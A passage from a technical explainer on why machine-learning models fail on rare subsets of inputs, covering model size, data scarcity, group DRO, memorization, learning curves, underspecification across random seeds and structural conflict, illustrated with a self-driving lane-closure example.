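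The training objective explains most of the disagreement. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models without reweighting, and the worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds whatever the model's size, so extra size could do little further harm. Pham and colleagues repeated those width experiments without reweighting and saw the worst-group error fall slightly or stay level. Size does harm only where reweighting has made a small model unusually good on the rare group, because that advantage disappears once the model is large enough to memorize its training examples.

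Pretraining explains why larger models sometimes improved. As networks grew, those trained from scratch stayed about the same on the worst group, while pretrained ones often got better. In their Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained network the same size and enlarged the model by adding random combinations of that network's outputs. This gave the model more capacity to memorize but no new information about the bird. A larger pretrained network may recognize the bird's shape more clearly, which would make this reliable feature easier to use, but neither team tested that explanation.

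Pham and colleagues sensibly recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, but a larger model won't be safe on that basis alone. In their Waterbirds results, ordinary training reached only 39% accuracy on the worst group, compared with a published 85% for group DRO, which uses group labels.

### Model size in driving

A car's computer limits how large its driving model can be, so limited capacity is a plausible cause when a car mishandles rare situations. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of size on Waymo models that predict how road users will move and plan the car's path. The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving, including construction zones and road closures. More training compute steadily reduced the average loss and improved driving in simulation. As compute increased, the best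 model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data.

The best driving model, though, was about 50 times smaller than the best language model for the same training budget. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models need more data to learn less common kinds of driving. If they are right, a lack of examples may limit a driving model on rare situations before its size does. To test this for construction zones, a developer would have to measure the error on them separately, first as the model grows and then as the number of construction-zone examples grows.

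## Data scarcity: the model fits the few examples but does not generalize

A model can get every rare training example right and still fail on new cases of the same kind.

### Perfect in training, poor in testing

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this pattern in all three datasets they tried. They took pretrained networks and trained them further on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI until they fitted the data almost perfectly:

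| Dataset | Smallest group in the training data | Worst-group accuracy, training | Worst-group accuracy, test | Average accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 100% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.8% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |

Neither optimization failure nor a capacity limit can explain these test errors, since the networks had fitted even their worst training group.

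The number of rare examples only partly explains how well a model does on them. The smallest group in CelebA has 25 times as many examples as the smallest group in Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy was lower on CelebA. The number of examples needed also depends on how strongly the rest of the data favours a misleading feature, such as the background behind a bird.

### How group DRO works

Sagawa and colleagues tried to improve the worst group with group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

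$$\min_w \max_g L_g(w)$$

As before, $L_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$. The algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$, and the weights always add up to 1. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group, draw an example from it and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
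3. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. If $\eta_q$ is 0.1 and the losses stay the same, then after ten visits to each group, the second has $e^{1.9} \approx 6.7$ times the weight of the first, or 87% of the total, so its examples have most of the influence on training.

Like reweighting, this achieves little once the network fits everything. Group DRO therefore needed strong regularization, meaning some restriction that keeps the network from fitting its training data perfectly. The researchers tried a much larger L2 penalty (1,000 times the usual one for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds) and, separately, stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

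| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

A stronger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI. Where regularization worked, it narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy but also caused some training errors. With ordinary training, those errors were mostly in the rare groups. Under the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training data fell to 35.7% for ordinary training, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

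Heavy regularization can mislead a developer about the cause of a failure. A heavily regularized model that gets most of its rare training examples wrong seems to have an optimization failure or a capacity limit, even when the real cause is data scarcity. The developer should therefore also check the training error of a model with ordinary regularization.

Even with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before comparing groups, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 examples and 0.03 to that of a group with 3,500. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy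 fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Giving all groups equal influence throughout training was less reliable. After a wider search for good settings, it came within six points of group DRO on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, worse than ordinary training, because training favored the rare group at the expense of others.

### Groups missing from the objective

Group DRO can only target groups that someone has labelled. What happens to the others?

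Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and a developer labels only A, so group DRO minimizes the loss on A alone. If the resulting model has a lower loss on A than the ordinary model, it must have a higher loss on B. Otherwise its average loss would be lower than the ordinary model's, which is already the lowest possible.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, proved a version of this for any number of groups. There is always at least one group whose omission means that either the ordinary model is already a best solution for the remaining groups, or some group DRO solution does worse than the ordinary model on the omitted group. The proof assumes ideal training, and it does not imply that group DRO does worse on every omitted group.

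In their experiments, groups left out of the training objective often benefited too. On the CheXpert chest X-ray dataset, they gave group DRO labels for race only and then tested every combination of race and gender. Worst-group accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training, though average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 80.9%. Labels for a single identity group also helped on CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or not. A developer can't count on this benefit, so the final test should include the omitted groups.

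### When memorizing is necessary

Strong regularization works partly by preventing a network from memorizing. But for some rare cases, memorizing may be the only way to get them right, as Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*

Data with a long tail contains many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a substantial share. In a training set of $n$ examples, some kinds will appear only once. If nothing else in the data indicates the right answer for such a kind, the model has to memorize it from that one example. Memorizing helps if the kind has a frequency of around $1/n$, because it will probably appear again, but not if the example is an outlier that will never recur. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a model has to memorize both to achieve the lowest expected error.

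Feldman defines memorization as the difference that an example makes to the model's answer on that same example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P(\text{right on } i \mid i \text{ in training}) - P(\text{right on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

If 95% of models trained with a picture classify it correctly, but only 20% of models trained without it do, the picture's memorization score is 0.75.

The cost of not memorizing depends on how common the singletons are, that is, the kinds that appeared exactly once. Each one that the model fails to fit raises its expected error by at least

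$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a kind picked at random. The formula gives the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once.

Feldman considers 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, a guess is wrong nine times in ten. A model that memorizes no singletons therefore has an error about 7 percentage points above the minimum (0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.07). The minimum is about 15%, because some kinds never appear in the training data.

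The share of singletons, examples that are the only one of their kind, also estimates the chance that the next input will be of a kind missing from the training data. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. If 12 of a developer's 40 construction zones are singletons, an estimated 30% of new construction zones will be of kinds that the data do not cover. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the zones are sorted into kinds, and it assumes that the 40 are a random sample.

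Feldman's argument also has limits. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that memorizing wrong labels may make a model worse when there are many of them. It adds that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

Group DRO's need for regularization is compatible with Feldman's argument for memorization because they concern different kinds of rarity. A waterbird on land has the same shape as a waterbird on water, so a network that learns the shape from common pictures can recognize the rare ones without memorizing them. In Feldman's model, a network can't learn anything about the rare cases from the common ones, so regularization strong enough to prevent memorization would reduce accuracy most on the rare cases.

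### Testing the long-tail argument

Measuring memorization directly would take millions of training runs, because a network would have to be retrained many times without each example in turn. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used far fewer runs. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, then compared the networks that had trained on a given image with those that had not. They did the same with 2,000 networks for ImageNet.

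About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorized images included atypical pictures as well as ambiguous and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which one memorized training image made a network at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify a particular test image correctly. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large.

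Finally, they retrained without the training images in these pairs. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. This accounted for almost all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%, so the removed images had helped almost exclusively with a few similar test images.

Some of the benefit of memorizing is an artefact of how people collected the images. The strongest pairs were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, though these made up less than a fifth of all pairs. The others usually looked alike without coming from the same series, so the main conclusion still holds. Memorizing mattered much less for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with thousands of similar examples of each digit, where the same search found only 35 pairs.

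### How quickly the error falls

Adding examples of a rare group should help, but by how much? The learning curve of Chen and colleagues depends only on the number of examples from the group itself. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, added a term for the total amount of data:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{a_g}{n_g^{p_g}} + \frac{b_g}{n^{q_g}} + c_g$$

The first term shrinks as the number of examples from the group, $n_g$, grows, and the second shrinks as the total number of examples, $n$, grows. The constant $c_g$ is the error that remains as both grow.

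Their fits for two datasets show how much the balance can vary. In one, a network classified pictures by whether the subject moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. Each group's fitted error depended only on the number of examples from that group. For animals, it falls from about 20% with 500 animal pictures to 14% with 1,000 and 5% with 10,000.

In the other dataset, the model predicted star ratings from book reviews. With a training set of 50,000 reviews, 10,000 of them about history books, the fitted curve implies that doubling the history reviews while keeping the total fixed would reduce the error on history reviews by less than 0.001 stars. Doubling the whole training set would reduce it by about 0.026. Rolf and colleagues warn that the individual parameters are uncertain, but paying to collect more history reviews specifically would clearly have been a poor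 use of money.

The same formula gives the best division of a fixed amount of training data. If $p$ and $q$ are the same for every group and $\gamma_g$ is group $g$'s share of real inputs, then the share of the training data that minimizes average error is

$$s_g = \frac{(\gamma_g a_g)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h a_h)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

Suppose a critical subset makes up 0.1% of inputs, $p = 0.5$, and $a_g$ is the same for the subset and the rest. The subset should then make up about 1% of the training data, ten times its natural share, even if the developer cares only about average error. If each error on the subset does a thousand times as much harm as an error elsewhere, its effective share $\gamma_g$ is a thousand times larger, and it should make up about half of the training data.

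Rolf and colleagues also tried using a pilot sample to choose how to divide the training data. They fitted the curves to 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then picked the mix with the lowest predicted error for the worse-off genre. On average this worked better than an equal split or the natural proportions, without raising the overall error. But a pilot this small can give only a rough idea of what to collect. For a new training set of 40,000 reviews, ten pilot samples recommended shares for the same genre ranging from almost nothing to 82%.

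Extra examples of a group sometimes make no difference. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied a group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its training data contained only older patients or none. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had seen none from that source in training.

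The effect of the training mix depended on how far apart the groups lay in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes just before its answer. If examples from two groups with the same correct answer overlap there, training on one group works almost as well as training on the other. Separation correlated with sensitivity to the training mix across four datasets, and it predicted the results for two large radiology models. Balancing their training data by X-ray view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

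A developer can measure this separation before paying for new data. The estimate is less reliable for very small groups, where it tends to be too high. Alloula and colleagues replaced common examples with rare ones instead of adding to the total, so their results don't directly show what a larger dataset would do.

### Rare facts in language models

Language models are useful for studying data scarcity because some facts appear in millions of training documents and others in only one. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence (*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, 2022). The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were 10,000.

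People with access to the relevant text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is good evidence that training on those documents had made the model more accurate.

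*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that accuracy rises both with how often a person or thing appears in the training text and with how often the particular name used in the question appears there.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored them from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. They fitted this formula to 16 of the models:

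$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19\big)$$

Here $P$ is the model's size in billions of weights, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. Ten times as much literature on a topic helped about as much as doubling the model's size, since $10^{0.46/1.48} \approx 2$.

Even the largest model tested did much worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million published works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. By the formula, a model would have to be about 30 times as large to score 0.90 on the second topic. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and the number of published works only approximates what the models saw in training.

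These results do not prove data scarcity in the sense used here, because neither Kandpal and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues checked whether the models had fitted the training documents. A model may lack a rare fact because training stopped too soon or because it lacked the capacity to store it, as in the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues.

Whatever the cause of a model's errors on rare facts, a system can reduce them by looking up relevant text and giving it to the model along with the question. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from Wikipedia, accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, and most for rare ones. This helps less with a car that fails to recognize a closed lane, because the car first has to recognize what to look up.

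### The curse of rarity in driving

Driving is a particularly hard case because dangerous events are so uncommon that almost all driving data contain very little information about them, and because these events vary in many ways at once (Liu and Feng, 2024, *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*). If a situation occurs once in a million miles, collecting 100 examples through ordinary driving takes about 100 million miles.

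Data scarcity is a bigger problem when the rare cases vary. If closed lanes differ in five respects, such as lighting, road layout and type of barrier, with four possibilities for each, there are 1,024 combinations. If all are equally likely, a random sample of 1,000 closed lanes will miss about 38% of the combinations.

A model that only memorizes whole scenes would fail on many of the combinations missing from its training data. It needs to learn the parts of a scene separately, so that it can recognize barriers at night even if its training data only shows them by day. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can help a model combine features in this way.

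### How to recognize data scarcity

A model that fails because of data scarcity has low error on the subset's training examples and high error on new ones, and its error on new examples falls steadily as more training examples from the subset are added. Testing for this requires keeping the model and training procedure the same throughout, since a larger model may need fewer examples.

A developer can test for this without collecting more data. With 400 examples of closed lanes, they can train on random selections of 100, 200 and 400 and measure the error on a separate test set. If the error falls from 40% to 29% to 21%, it is shrinking by about 28% with each doubling, the same rate as for the animal pictures above. At that rate, 800 examples would bring it to roughly 15%. Each training size needs several selections and several random seeds, because one lucky run could create or hide a trend.

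Training examples, like test examples, have to be independent, so a hundred frames from one construction zone add little more than a single frame would. If frames from the same zone also end up in the test set, the model may appear to generalize when it has only memorized that zone.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. The labels may be wrong, the inputs may lack the necessary information, or the new examples may resemble those already in the training set. The rest of the data may also favour a misleading feature so strongly that a few hundred more exceptions make no difference. Discarding common examples, or training with group DRO and strong regularization, would help check this last possibility.

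### Choosing a remedy

Retraining only the last layer takes less compute than the other remedies. The developer keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new last layer on a small dataset with balanced groups or classes. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, training only the last layer took 1/720 of the time needed to train the whole network.

Gourabathina and colleagues compared methods of this kind without group labels. Deep Feature Reweighting, a standard version, raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, but it lowered average accuracy on CheXpert by more than nine points. On MultiNLI, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Another version, which gives more weight to examples that are difficult for the network, reduced worst-group accuracy on records of heart patients from 93.3% to 52.7%.

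Their own method, MARLA, changes the last layer only along the few directions in which difficult examples vary most. It reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 69.7% on MultiNLI, and did not have the same problem with the heart patients. But no method that changes only the last layer can use a feature that the earlier layers fail to compute. For example, if the earlier layers haven't learned to distinguish an arrow board from a billboard, changing the last layer won't enable the network to tell them apart.

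In adversarial search, people look for inputs that make the model fail and add them to the training data. Ziegler and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) with a filter meant to block story passages in which someone gets hurt. Afterwards, people needed about twice as long to find a new failure: 26 minutes instead of 13 with a search tool, and 44 instead of 20 without one. Performance on ordinary test passages did not change. The method is useful when random sampling would almost never produce a failure, but the time needed to find a failure doesn't measure how often the model fails, and people may overlook whole categories of failure.

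Simulation can supply thousands of scenes with closed lanes, in any light and layout. Each extra scene takes little work once the simulator exists, but the model may learn details found only in simulated images, so the added scenes have helped only if error falls on real ones. The separation test of Alloula and colleagues might give an early warning, since simulated scenes are less likely to help if they lie far from real ones in the network's representation.

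Targeted collection avoids that problem but can be very expensive. If the error shrinks as fast as it did for the animal pictures, halving it takes about 4.4 times as many examples. If rare driving is as infrequent as Xu and colleagues found in Waymo's logs, expanding a collection of it from 1,000 to 4,400 miles would mean searching at least ten million more miles. If the error shrinks as slowly as Rolf and colleagues estimated for skin lesions in older patients, halving it would take 32 times as many examples. For construction zones, sending cars to announced roadworks would probably cost far less than waiting to encounter them by chance.

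## Underspecification: equally good training runs behave differently

Training data may not determine how a model behaves on rare inputs, even when the model fits that data and has low held-out error. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this problem, underspecification, is a key reason models behave badly after deployment.

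### The set of near-equivalent models

The models that a developer can't tell apart by their held-out error form a set:

$$F^* = \{\, f \in F : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $F$ contains every model that the chosen network can express, $R(f)$ is a model's average error on inputs from the same source as the training data, $R_{\min}$ is the lowest such error in $F$, and $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small for the developer to care about. The set of models whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of $R_{\min}$ is also called a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) note in *Predicting is not Understanding* that work on Rashomon sets mostly concerns familiar kinds of input, whereas underspecification is about what the models do on unfamiliar ones.

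A large set of equally good models is harmless if its members behave the same way in every case that matters. For example, two networks with very different weights may both stop for every closed lane.

Models in the set can, however, disagree widely on a rare subset. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 percentage points and the subset makes up 0.1% of inputs, one model can get every case in it right and another can get every case wrong, with both still in the set. So average error on the held-out data may not show how the finished model will treat critical cases, even when the data includes them.

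### An example with two features

Suppose a model classifies a lane as open or closed. The feature $x_1$ is 1 if an arrow board is lit and −1 if not, and $x_2$ is 1 if there are cones and −1 if not. A lane is closed exactly when the board is lit, so the right answer is $x_1$. The model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and a positive output means "closed".

In every training picture, the board and the cones appear together or not at all, so $x_1 = x_2$. The output is then $(w_1+w_2)x_1$, and the squared loss is the same for every picture:

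$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = w_1+w_2-1$$

Both weights have the same gradient, so each step changes them by the same amount. Their sum moves to 1, and their difference never changes.

Now a car meets a lit arrow board without cones. The input is (1, −1) and the output is $w_1 - w_2$, exactly the quantity that training left alone. Four runs might end like this:

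| Run | Starting weights | Final weights | Training and held-out error | Output for a board without cones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0 | 0.4 (closed) |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.1 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0 | −0.3 (open) |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0 | −0.4 (open) |
| 4 | 0.5, −0.7 | 1.10, −0.10 | 0 | 1.2 (closed) |

Runs 2 and 3 would send the car into the closed lane. If each starting weight is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so half of all seeds produce a model that fails.

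The remedies for the other causes don't help here. Longer training doesn't change the difference between the two weights. Neither does Adam, because weights that always have the same gradient get the same step. Reweighting multiplies both gradients by the same factor, so the difference still doesn't change. A larger model is unnecessary, since the weights (1, 0) are already right on every input. Ten million more pictures of the same kind would still have $x_1 = x_2$.

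### How to test for underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues' test is simple, though it multiplies the cost of training:

1. Retrain the model several times, changing only the random seed.
2. Confirm that the runs have practically the same held-out error. A run that does clearly worse has just trained badly, and ordinary validation would catch it.
3. Put every run through stress tests and compare the results.

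They used three kinds of stress test. Some measured performance on inputs from one group, such as patients with a particular skin type. Others used data from a different source, such as a new camera. The rest compared a model's answers on inputs that differed in only one way, such as otherwise identical sentences about a man and a woman.

They then looked at three properties of the results. The first is size, meaning how much more the runs differ on the stress test than on held-out data. The second is unpredictability, meaning how poorly held-out error predicts performance on the stress test. The variation is a problem mainly when it is unpredictable, because otherwise a developer could pick the run with the lowest held-out error. The third is whether the differences are systematic, meaning that some runs rely on a different pattern from others instead of just making a few different mistakes.

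How many runs a developer needs depends on how common the bad ones are. In the two-feature example, five runs have about a 94% chance of revealing the problem by disagreeing. If only 5% of seeds produce a dangerous model, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing them all, and a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Photographs, eyes, skin and genes

In the 2020 paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points between runs. On pixelated versions of those images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large.

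Sampling error can't explain that, because with 50,000 test images its standard deviation is at most about 0.22 percentage points, the value for a model that is right half the time. Success on one kind of damaged image was also a weak predictor of success on another. A plain-language account, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), illustrates this by following one arbitrarily chosen run through tests with pixelation, motion blur, and altered contrast and brightness. D'Amour and Heller also report that a much larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, showed a similar pattern when only the seed of its final training stage changed. Pretraining on more data therefore doesn't automatically solve the problem.

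Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina differed only in their random seeds. On images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their performance varied more than their ordinary test results would have suggested. How well a model worked at a hospital using that camera would therefore have depended partly on its seed.

For skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy on some skin types varied more. This evidence is much weaker, because most of the variation could be sampling noise. For instance, if a model is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy on a group of 100 photographs has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Some of the skin types are probably also wrong, because trained laypeople estimated them from old photographs.

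Both medical systems were research versions that the team had validated only on randomly held-out data. D'Amour and Heller point out that medical guidelines and regulators call for further checks before a product reaches patients. The experiments show what those checks need to catch, but they don't measure how often approved products have the problem.

Underspecification can also affect what a model relies on. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, first learns general patterns from a large body of text and is then fine-tuned, or trained further on a specific task. D'Amour and colleagues ran the first stage five times and fine-tuned each resulting model 20 times per task. One task was to work out which person a pronoun referred to. A model that associates nurses with women can use this as a shortcut, but it will then tend to make mistakes when the nurse is a man. How strongly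 the models relied on such associations depended on the seed. Models from the same first-stage run tended to resemble one another, which suggests that the differences between runs were systematic.

In a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, the random seed affected how much the predictions depended on the patient's physiology and how much on the way the hospital operates. Signals from the hospital's operations may be useless in a hospital with different routines.

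The genetic example is the closest real counterpart to the arrow board and the cones. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so several neighbours can predict the trait about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed in which variant represented each cluster of neighbours. The choice of variants made little difference in the training population, but it affected how well a score worked in another population, where neighbouring variants may be correlated differently.

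Later studies have found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) report that six runs of a speech recognizer differed by at most 0.04 points in word error rate on familiar recordings but by 8.57 points on a different collection. The run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the other collection. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that comparisons between medical imaging models should allow for such variation. However, some of the spread between runs can come from the test set itself, as *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* argues.

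### One hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found an extreme case. They fine-tuned a single pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% accuracy on held-out sentence pairs.

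The researchers then used a stress test called HANS. It includes pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A model can do well on MultiNLI with the crude rule that a sentence implies anything made out of its own words, and HANS shows whether it has learned that rule. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 runs on five kinds of pair where the rule is wrong:

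| What makes the rule fail | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

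Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a run that scores 0% applies the wrong rule to these sentences every time. Even the best of the 100 runs were only modestly better than guessing, so choosing one of them would have reduced the problem without solving it.

A developer who compared the runs' individual answers on held-out data would still have noticed little. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MultiNLI pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on another 526, some of which were arguably mislabeled.

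The differences on HANS also seem to be systematic. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs that handled word overlap relatively well and the runs that used the crude rule lie in separate basins of the training loss. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, and moving between basins means passing through weights that fit the data worse. A little more training is therefore unlikely to move a run from one basin to the other.

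### When every run fails in the same way

Nearly all of the 100 runs got passive sentences wrong. The error might come from the pretrained BERT that all 100 started from, rather than from the fine-tuning data. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the runs would have varied even more if the pretraining had been repeated too.

Training can also favour one solution so strongly that changing the seed rarely produces another. Suppose that cones are more conspicuous than the arrow board, so that $x_2 = 2x_1$ in every training picture. The gradient for $w_2$ is then always twice the gradient for $w_1$. Starting from weights near zero, training ends near

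$$w_1 = 0.2, \qquad w_2 = 0.4$$

which fits the data perfectly, since 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. For a lit board without cones, the input is now (1, −2) and the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, or "open". If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, only about one run in 2,500 gets this picture right. Yet the weights (1, 0) fit the training data just as well, and they are right on the rare picture too.

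A developer who retrained this model 50 times would probably see 50 identical failures and no sign of underspecification. Agreement between seeds is therefore poor evidence that the data determine a behaviour, although disagreement is good evidence that they don't. Finding other models that fit the data equally well may take a deliberate search. Teney and colleagues train several models at once, with a penalty that pushes them to use different features. On questions about photographs, this produced three models that gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the image.

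### Structural conflict

In the examples so far, a model that handled the rare case correctly would have had the same held-out error as one that didn't. D'Amour and colleagues treat a structural conflict between the training data and the conditions of use as a separate kind of failure. Under such a conflict, the correct model has a higher average error, so ordinary model selection rejects it.

A change to the lane example shows the difference. Suppose that open and closed lanes are equally common, that glare makes the camera misread the arrow board 10% of the time, and that cones give the right answer 98% of the time. The two kinds of error occur independently. When the board and the cones disagree, the cones are right more often, so the model with the lowest average error follows the cones every time:

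| The model follows | Average error | Error where the cones are misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The arrow board | 10% | 10% |
| The cones | 2% | 100% |

Every seed will lead to the second model if training goes well. More data with the same mix will only make that outcome more certain. A developer who measures progress by average error will see that error fall from 10% to 2% while the error on the pictures with misleading cones rises from 10% to 100%.

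So if structural conflict is the cause, a comparison of many different models should show that those with better average accuracy are worse on the subset. Underspecification doesn't produce this pattern.

### Better models that do worse on most patients

When researchers compared many models on data from a new source, the models that had done best on the original source usually did best on the new one too. Until recently, this regularity, known as accuracy on the line, suggested that patterns that help on the original source but hurt on others were uncommon in practice.

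Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed that the regularity can be an effect of averaging. Their method, OODSelect, works in four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models that differ in architecture, pretraining and settings.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from the original source, and record which examples from the new source it gets right.
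3. Search for a set $s$ of $S$ new examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest correlation with their accuracy on the original source:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{original}},\, \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\big) \quad \text{with } |s| = S$$

4. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the search.

Researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to distinguish images with a medical finding from those without one, then tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data was 0.86, so models that did better on the first generally did better on the second. But on a subset of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60. Some of the best models on the original data were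 among the worst on these patients, according to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

The researchers counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The largest subsets with a reversal varied a lot between datasets:

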